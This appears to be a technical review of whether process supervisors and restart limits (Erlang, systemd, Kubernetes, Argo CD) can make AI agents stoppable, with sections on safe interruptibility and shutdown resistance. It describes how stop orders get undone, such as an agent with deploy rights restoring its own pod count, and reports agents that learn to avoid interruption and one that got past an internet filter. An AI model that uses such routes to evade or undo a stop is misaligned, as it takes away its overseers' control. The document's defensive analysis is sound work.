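An Erlang process restarts with an empty memory, and the nearest equivalent for an agent is a new conversation. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) recommends discarding the old conversation because it may contain the confusion that caused the failure. Zhu cites research showing that models correct themselves unreliably without outside feedback. The restarted agent receives the last accepted checkpoint, evidence about the error and a narrower task.

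A clean start can also save money. Ten attempts in the growing conversation described earlier used 290,000 input tokens. If each attempt began with a 5,000-token summary instead, the ten first calls would use 50,000 in total.

After a clean restart, the model may repeat a mistake it no longer has any record of. Zhu's evidence about the error is meant to prevent this. Wei keeps the history of failures away from the working steps and lets the planner use it only in a new plan, so a plain retry depends on the model happening to answer differently. Chen and colleagues build the new conversation from confirmed facts and leave out tool results the Host has isolated, which suits a system under attack. None of them has measured whether a clean restart works better than continuing the old conversation.

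### Actions that a restarted agent may repeat

Suppose an agent refunds a customer $100 and its machine fails before saving the result. The saved memory still lists the refund as the next step, so an agent restored from it issues the refund again. If the agent instead records the refund as done before sending it, and the machine fails between the two steps, the customer never gets the money. Even without a crash, a timeout can leave it unclear whether the refund went through, because the bank may have processed the request before the connection failed.

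Candea's solution was to make requests safe to repeat. For example, the orchestrator can create a unique number for the refund and save it before sending the request, and the bank can ignore any later request with the same number. The orchestrator has to keep this number itself because a language model may word the second request differently, so comparing the two texts might not show that they concern the same refund. Babu and Agrawal recommend checks of this kind for purchases, account changes and outgoing messages, possibly with confirmation from a person, but did not test them.

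Chen and colleagues have the Host record each call before sending it. After an interruption, the Host checks outside records to find out what happened. It may repeat an action that definitely did not take place, and it keeps the result of one that did. If it can't tell whether the action took place, it does not repeat it. This may leave a task unfinished, but for a payment that is usually better than paying twice. The experiments did not test the harder case, in which an action takes place but its call still times out, because the false timeouts blocked each call before it reached the tool.

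Wei proposes sorting the steps by their effects in advance. The system could freely retry a step that only reads data, but it would allow fewer retries for deletions, other changes and messages to outsiders. Zhu proposes rebuilding the agent's state from a log of accepted events instead of having the model redo the task. The system would not repeat logged actions, but the log could be missing an action that had only just taken place, so the system would also need to check the outside world.

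Developers can avoid some of these restarts. According to Ge and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers had to release updates while their research agents were partway through long tasks. They ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually so that running agents could finish.

### Calling a person or trying forever

Zhu uses Erlang's restart limit to escalate failures to a person. A failure moves from a temporary worker to the specialist agent in charge of it, then to a reviewer and finally to a human. Each handover includes the agent's claims, its evidence, its confidence and the cost of the work, so the recipient has more to start from than a failed status.

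In Zhu's 2026 framework, a worker may retry only after a transient fault. It immediately escalates any fault that will clearly recur, such as a missing permission. If a fault affects several groups of agents, a circuit breaker acts on the whole organisation. Zhu also caps spending for each task, each group and the organisation. OneManCompany, another 2026 framework that Zhu discusses, also retries and escalates.

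Zhu mentions three restarts as a prototype setting but gives no time window. The window matters because one agent attempt can take a long time. If each attempt fails after 40 minutes, a limit of three restarts per hour never takes effect. Counting failures per task would avoid this.

When nobody is available to receive a handover, Zhu's agents continue only with reversible work that people approved in advance and postpone riskier decisions. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but reports no results, so it remains unknown whether the evidence helps people fix problems faster or whether they receive too many handovers to read.

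*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a working open-source framework that sets no limit on restarts. It is designed for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories. A user describes what an agent should do, such as turning on a lamp when a camera detects a person, and a language model writes the code. If the agent crashes, a supervisor in the style of Erlang's one_for_one restarts only that agent and reloads its saved data. After a run of crashes, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then up to an hour, but the supervisor keeps restarting the agent. The developers reason that most outages end, whereas an agent that was no longer restarted would stay down until someone noticed.

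This is a sensible choice for a home camera or temperature sensor. One restart an hour is only 24 attempts a day, and the agent comes back by itself within about an hour of a long outage ending. But like a systemd service without a start limit, the agent still needs an alarm in case it never recovers.

If an agent's code fails to compile, Wactorz reports the problem to the user, because a restart can't fix it. If the code runs but repeatedly raises an error, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to the language model for repair.

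In a recorded demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counted detected people and divided the count by zero when it reached ten. The agent failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote its code, and the count continued to 11 and 12. The new code no longer divided by zero, although the user had asked for that. Kasnesis and colleagues write that a repair "restores liveness, not intent." The whole demonstration, including other tasks, cost $0.13 in model use.

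This was one run with a deliberate fault, and the developers report no success rates for repairs. They also describe no limit on the model's repair attempts, so a fault it can't fix could lead to repeated charges. Reloading saved data preserved the count, but it would also preserve damaged data, as Spirit's flash memory did.

Whether an agent should keep trying depends on what each attempt can do. An agent that only reads a sensor can retry every hour with little expense or risk. An agent that issues refunds should stop after a few failures and call a person, who can check which refunds have already gone out.

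## Whether a restart limit makes an AI system stoppable

An operator may need to stop a refund agent that has never failed, for example because it is paying the wrong customers. A restart limit can't do this, because it only counts failures. Three different events can end a process:

- **Crash:** a fault ends the process, and the supervisor normally restarts it.
- **Giving up:** the supervisor reaches its restart limit and leaves the process down.
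- **Ordered stop:** a person or an authorised program decides that the process should end, even if it is working normally. It should stay down until somebody with the authority to do so reverses the decision.

If a supervisor treats a deliberate stop as a crash, it will restart the process. Erlang, systemd and Kubernetes each have a way to prevent this, but it works only if the operator gives the stop order in the right place.

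### How supervisors handle an order to stop

An Elixir user reported in the forum thread *Why doesn't a Supervisor worker gets auto-restarted after `Supervisor.terminate_child` is called* that a supervisor restarted a worker, a permanent child, when the user killed its process directly. The same worker stayed down when the user called `terminate_child`, which tells the supervisor to end the worker.

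Whether a process stays stopped depends less on its exit reason than on whether the supervisor ended it. An exit with the reason "normal" or "shutdown" keeps a transient child down but not a permanent one. The terminate_child command works on both because the supervisor itself stops the child.

However, the supervisor keeps the stopped child on its list and can restart it later, according to the current Erlang/OTP manual. An operator can delete the child from the list, but the deletion is lost if the supervisor itself restarts. Suppose an operator stops one of two workers, and the other then crashes too often. The supervisor exceeds its restart limit and escalates by terminating. Its parent then starts a new copy of the supervisor, which starts both workers, including the one the operator stopped.

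Systemd also leaves a service down after "systemctl stop", but it may restart the service if an administrator kills the process directly. The ordinary kill command sends a termination signal, and systemd treats death from that signal as a clean exit. It then restarts the service if the restart setting is "always", but not if it is "on-failure". It treats death from "kill -9" as a crash and restarts the service under both settings.

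After a stop command, systemd signals the service to stop, waits for a set time and then kills it. But according to the systemd manual, some services can extend this deadline repeatedly by sending messages. This lets a database finish saving its data, but it also gives the service some control over its own shutdown. Erlang normally gives a worker five seconds to clean up before killing it. A programmer can remove that deadline, but the whole tree's shutdown then depends on the worker finishing, much as the Spirit rover's shutdown depended on its file system.

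A stopped systemd service can start again if a person or another service requests it, if data arrives on its socket, or if the machine reboots and the service is set to start at boot. An administrator can mask the service to make systemd refuse every start until somebody removes the mask.

Deleting a Kubernetes pod stops its containers, but a ReplicaSet replaces pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason" (Kubernetes, *ReplicaSet*). To keep the program down, the operator has to set the ReplicaSet's desired number of pods to zero or delete the ReplicaSet together with its pods. If a Deployment manages the ReplicaSet, the operator has to make the change in the Deployment.

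Some actions that look like stops leave the program running. An operator can isolate a pod for inspection by changing its label, but the controller then creates a replacement while the original keeps running. An operator can also delete a ReplicaSet with an option that leaves its pods running. Even after a correct stop command, pods may take a long time to shut down. Since version 1.35, Kubernetes has by default reported how many of a ReplicaSet's pods are still shutting down, which helps an operator check that the stop has finished.

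Another program may overwrite the desired number of pods. Argo CD keeps a Kubernetes cluster in line with files stored in Git, a version control system. By default it doesn't reverse changes that people make directly to the cluster, but it does if its self-heal option is on. If the file in Git specifies three pods and an operator sets the number to zero in the cluster, Argo CD then changes it back to three. To keep the number at zero, the operator has to change the file or switch off self-heal.

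| Order | Where the stop is recorded | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a process directly | Nowhere | Its supervisor, depending on the restart setting |
| terminate_child in Erlang | The supervisor's memory | A restart command, or a restart of the supervisor |
| systemctl stop | Systemd's memory | A start request, incoming data or a reboot |
| Delete a pod in a ReplicaSet | Nowhere that prevents a replacement | The ReplicaSet's controller |
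| Set the number of pods to zero | The cluster's store | Anyone allowed to edit it, or Argo CD with self-heal |
| Set the number to zero in Git | The Git repository | Anyone allowed to change the file |

None of these results depends on the restart limit, which controls how long a supervisor tries to recover a failing process. Whether people can stop a process and keep it stopped depends on where they record the stop and who or what can overwrite that record.

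### A finite limit inside an endless one

Large systems often have nested supervisors. Suppose an Erlang program runs in a Kubernetes container under the usual Always restart policy. Its lower supervisor allows ten restarts in 60 seconds and its top supervisor allows three, so the top supervisor shuts down after 44 crashes. The Erlang runtime then exits, which stops the container. Once the kubelet's restart delay has reached its cap, the kubelet waits five minutes and restarts the container, and the supervisors' restart lists are empty again.

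If the worker process crashes immediately each time, and the running time is ignored, the worker crashes this many times a day:

288 container restarts × 44 crashes = 12,672

If each run of the worker lasts one second, the 44 crashes take 44 seconds and the full cycle takes 344 seconds. The worker then crashes about 11,050 times a day.

A slightly slower crash loop produces far more crashes. If the worker runs for two seconds before each crash, the lower supervisor exits every 22 seconds. At most three of these exits fall within any 60 seconds, so the top supervisor never exceeds its restart limit and the container never exits. The worker crashes 43,200 times a day without the kubelet detecting anything wrong.

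The Erlang tree is limited to 44 crashes only within a single run of the container. The total number of crashes is finite only if every level has a limit and reports its failure to the next. An outer level that restarts forever keeps renewing the inner levels' allowance, and an inner level that restarts forever never reports a failure for the outer levels to count.

An operator could run the same program as a Job with six retries. That allows seven runs of 44 crashes each, or 308 crashes in total, after which Kubernetes leaves the Job in the failed state. If a CronJob creates the Job every night, the total is again unlimited.

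The layers also affect the order in which an operator should stop things. If the operator kills the worker first, any supervisor above it may restart it. It is safer to record the stop in the outermost place from which an automatic program restores the system, then work inwards and check that no copies remain. In this example, which uses Argo CD with self-heal, the operator would change the file in Git, wait for the desired number of pods in the cluster to reach zero, and confirm that the last pod had gone.

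### Conditions for using the pattern with AI agents

A restart limit can help make an AI agent stoppable if giving up leads to the same lasting state as an ordered stop. This requires four conditions:

1. The agent can't change the count or the record of a stop.
2. Both survive a restart of the supervisor.
3. Both cover every copy of the agent and any work it has handed to other agents.
4. When the limit is reached, the agent enters a safe stopped state that only a person can end.

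**The agent's reach.** An instruction that tells a language model to stop after three failures doesn't meet the first condition, because it relies on the model to count the failures and obey. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. Under its definition, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must not be able to tamper with those controls.

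A standard Erlang supervisor doesn't provide this separation. It accepts commands from any process that can address it, so one child could tell it to restart another that an operator had stopped. This design is reasonable when a single team writes and trusts all the code. Systemd provides better separation if the agent runs without administrator rights, although the agent may be able to influence its own stop deadline. In Kubernetes, the separation depends on the permissions of the agent's account. A coding agent that can deploy software could set its own desired number of pods back to three.

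Restarts can erase the counts that Erlang supervisors, systemd and the kubelet keep, so none of them meets the second condition. A Kubernetes Job avoids this because its controller keeps the failure count in the cluster's store. An agent's supervisor could similarly record each attempt in a separate database before starting it, and count it against a total allowance that later attempts can't refill.

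The supervisor then needs a rule for when it can't read the database. If it starts the agent anyway, a database outage cancels every stop. If it refuses, the same outage keeps healthy agents down. Refusing is better for an agent that pays refunds, while starting may be better for one that only reads a temperature sensor.

If each copy of an agent has its own limit of three restarts, 20 copies have 60 restarts among them, and an agent that can copy itself can raise that total by making more copies. A single restart limit for the whole task avoids this. Stopping all the copies is harder. When systemd stops a service, it can end the service's remaining processes on that machine, but it doesn't control work that the service has sent elsewhere.

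*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers large groups of interacting agents, calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent starts or delegates to another agent. Tracking may still miss some processes, but revoking the agent's passwords and access keys would prevent a forgotten copy of the agent from making further changes through the accounts they unlock, even if nobody could find and end that copy.

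Solaris's SMF comes close to meeting the fourth condition, because a failed service stays in maintenance until an administrator clears it. A systemd service that has reached its start limit waits for a new start request, but a program can make that request. An Erlang tree inside an ordinary Kubernetes container restarts after at most five minutes.

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that automated monitors may need permission to stop agents, since they can react much faster than people, and that a system also needs a safe way to resume work after a mistaken stop. Both proposals fit the fourth condition if programs may stop an agent but only people may resume it. But a person must then respond to every false alarm, and an attacker who can trigger alarms can keep the agent stopped. This rule is worth adopting only where an unwanted restart would do more harm than waiting for a person.

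None of the three supervisors meets all four conditions by default. Engineers can use existing tools to add the missing parts, which are a separate store for the restart count, restricted permissions, a list of all running copies, and a locked stopped state. The safety of the resulting system also depends on matters that process supervisors were not designed to handle.

### Harm without a crash

The first objection is that an agent can do harm without exiting, as when the refund agent pays the wrong customers. Lowering the restart limit, even to zero, would not prevent this.

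Systemd can also end a service after a maximum running time, whether or not anything has gone wrong, although some services can request an extension of that deadline too. A token budget can end a task in the same way. These limits bound the amount of harm if it grows with time or use. Ending a payment agent's session after an hour limits how many refunds it can make, provided that no supervisor starts another session immediately. It doesn't limit the size of each refund, so the agent could still issue a single refund of a million dollars within the hour.

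It is better to have a monitor or a person judge what the agent is doing and order the stop, and have the supervisor carry out the order and keep the agent down. A supervisor failure can then make a correct judgement useless, but even a perfect stop can't compensate for a monitor that misses the harm. The Singapore Consensus leaves the thresholds for intervention to whoever deploys the agent, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects where necessary, since ending the process doesn't recover money already lost.

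AI companies ordered stops of this kind in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026).

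In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies acted because of what their agents had done or might do, which a crash count would not have revealed. People also decided when the work could resume, but in each case they worked for the company that wanted to finish it.

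### Agents that avoid being stopped

The second objection to borrowing a design meant for ordinary programs is that an AI agent may ignore an order to stop, delay it or interfere with the mechanism. Unlike a crashed web server, an agent pursues a task, and being stopped usually prevents it from completing that task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the latest published tests, found that current AI models usually complied with orders to stop, but that no model did so in every situation.

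The theory of safe interruptibility examines one way such behaviour could arise in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches off the robot and carries it indoors. The interrupted trips earn nothing, so the robot could learn to stay inside, although its designers want it to go out.

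They also gave an example with exact values. An agent can repeat a safe action that earns 0.9 each time. It can instead take an action that earns 1 but leads to a place where an operator may interrupt it, and an interrupted step earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always take the safe action | 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8 |
| Take the other action, with no interruptions | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 |
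| Take the other action, with an interruption at least half the time | At most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 |

In the last row, the middle term is halved because the agent earns that reward no more than half the time, and the final 0.5 is the most that all later steps can add. An agent that learns to treat interruptions as part of its task will choose 1.8 over 1.75, so it will never enter the place where the operator could interrupt it. The agent only has to be able to learn which actions earn more, and doesn't have to fear being switched off.

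Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during learning, it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the best action available afterwards, even if an operator forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions lower its estimates and the agent learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this by basing the estimate on an action the agent would have chosen itself.

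The guarantee has a cost. If an operator always interrupted the agent in the same place, it might never explore enough to learn the task. The proof therefore lets the agent ignore the stop button some of the time, less and less as it gains experience. Under one schedule in the proof, the probability of obeying is:

1 − c / √(number of visits to the current state)

The constant c can be any number greater than 0 and at most 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys the button 90 percent of the time after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start, but the probability never reaches 100 percent. That may be acceptable for a robot learning in a warehouse, but an operator who needs to prevent a serious accident would want a second switch that works every time.

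*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a programmer can add an interruption rule to any policy (a method of choosing actions), but that the rule may change what the agents learn. An external kill switch reliably ends the current run, but it has the same limitation. If developers later train the agent on interrupted runs scored as failures, the agent may learn to avoid being stopped.

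The proofs don't cover today's language models. The Q-learning result assumes a limited number of situations that the agent can always return to, so it excludes irreversible mistakes. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, but Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods could easily be made safe in this way. They also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward. Their work therefore adds a fifth condition to the other four, that training must not reward an agent for avoiding stops, but provides no method for meeting it in current systems.

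Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that agents will resist shutdown when it matters most. A common argument that they will resist is that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these may outweigh the benefit of continuing. An agent that knows little about the consequences of its actions can also infer from an urgent order to stop that continuing may do serious harm, which gives it a reason to stop if it cares about the harm.

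Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume that every capable agent will resist its operators. It is a weaker reason to rely on an agent's cooperation, because it depends on the agent caring about people's wishes and interpreting the order correctly. An operator may need to stop the agent because one of these conditions has failed.

Some researchers try to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad examines one such method, by Cullen and colleagues, and finds that it can reduce performance. For example, if a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two, an agent trained to have no preference between the two lengths chooses each half the time and averages 1.5 coins. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects two. The loss grows if the long run offers more coins.

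An external stop avoids this drawback because it doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. This is the best reply to the second objection, because process supervisors can end a program without its cooperation and engineers can use the same method on an agent. The reply holds only while the first condition is met. Supervisors protect against faulty programs that accidentally interfere with them, but a capable agent might deliberately search for a weakness, so engineers should test the stop against an agent that is trying to get around it.

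### Services that are dangerous when off

The third objection is that stopping can do harm. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation can't simply stop, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. Thorstad points out that the right response to a shutdown request depends on the circumstances. A rule that always ends in shutdown would be wrong for some systems, as would a restart limit that shuts down a critical controller after three brief faults.

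Some software can still run in the stopped state. In Orseau and Armstrong's theory, an interruption makes the agent temporarily follow a different set of actions, such as stepping away from the edge of a cliff. Engineers can apply this idea by handing control to a simpler program. The ventilation would keep running at a fixed safe setting while the agent was down, much as Spirit could run without its flash memory.

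The Singapore Consensus recommends several degrees of intervention, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and finally ending it. It also recommends a way to redirect an agent without stopping the whole workflow. If an agent is moving a database, an operator could block new steps, let the current step finish or reverse it, and then end the agent. But each milder intervention leaves the agent running for longer, and some depend on its cooperation. They therefore need a time limit, after which the supervisor ends the agent anyway.

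Planned stops raise another difficulty, because an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that knows it will be interrupted at 2 a.m. every night to prepare its work so that the interruption does little damage, and they thought this might need a completely different solution. Ordinary supervisors solve a simpler version of this problem by warning a process and giving it a few seconds to clean up.

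Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state.

The EU has postponed this duty. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. Article 14 doesn't mention automatic restarts, but a button that deletes a pod would hardly serve its purpose if a controller replaced the pod seconds later.
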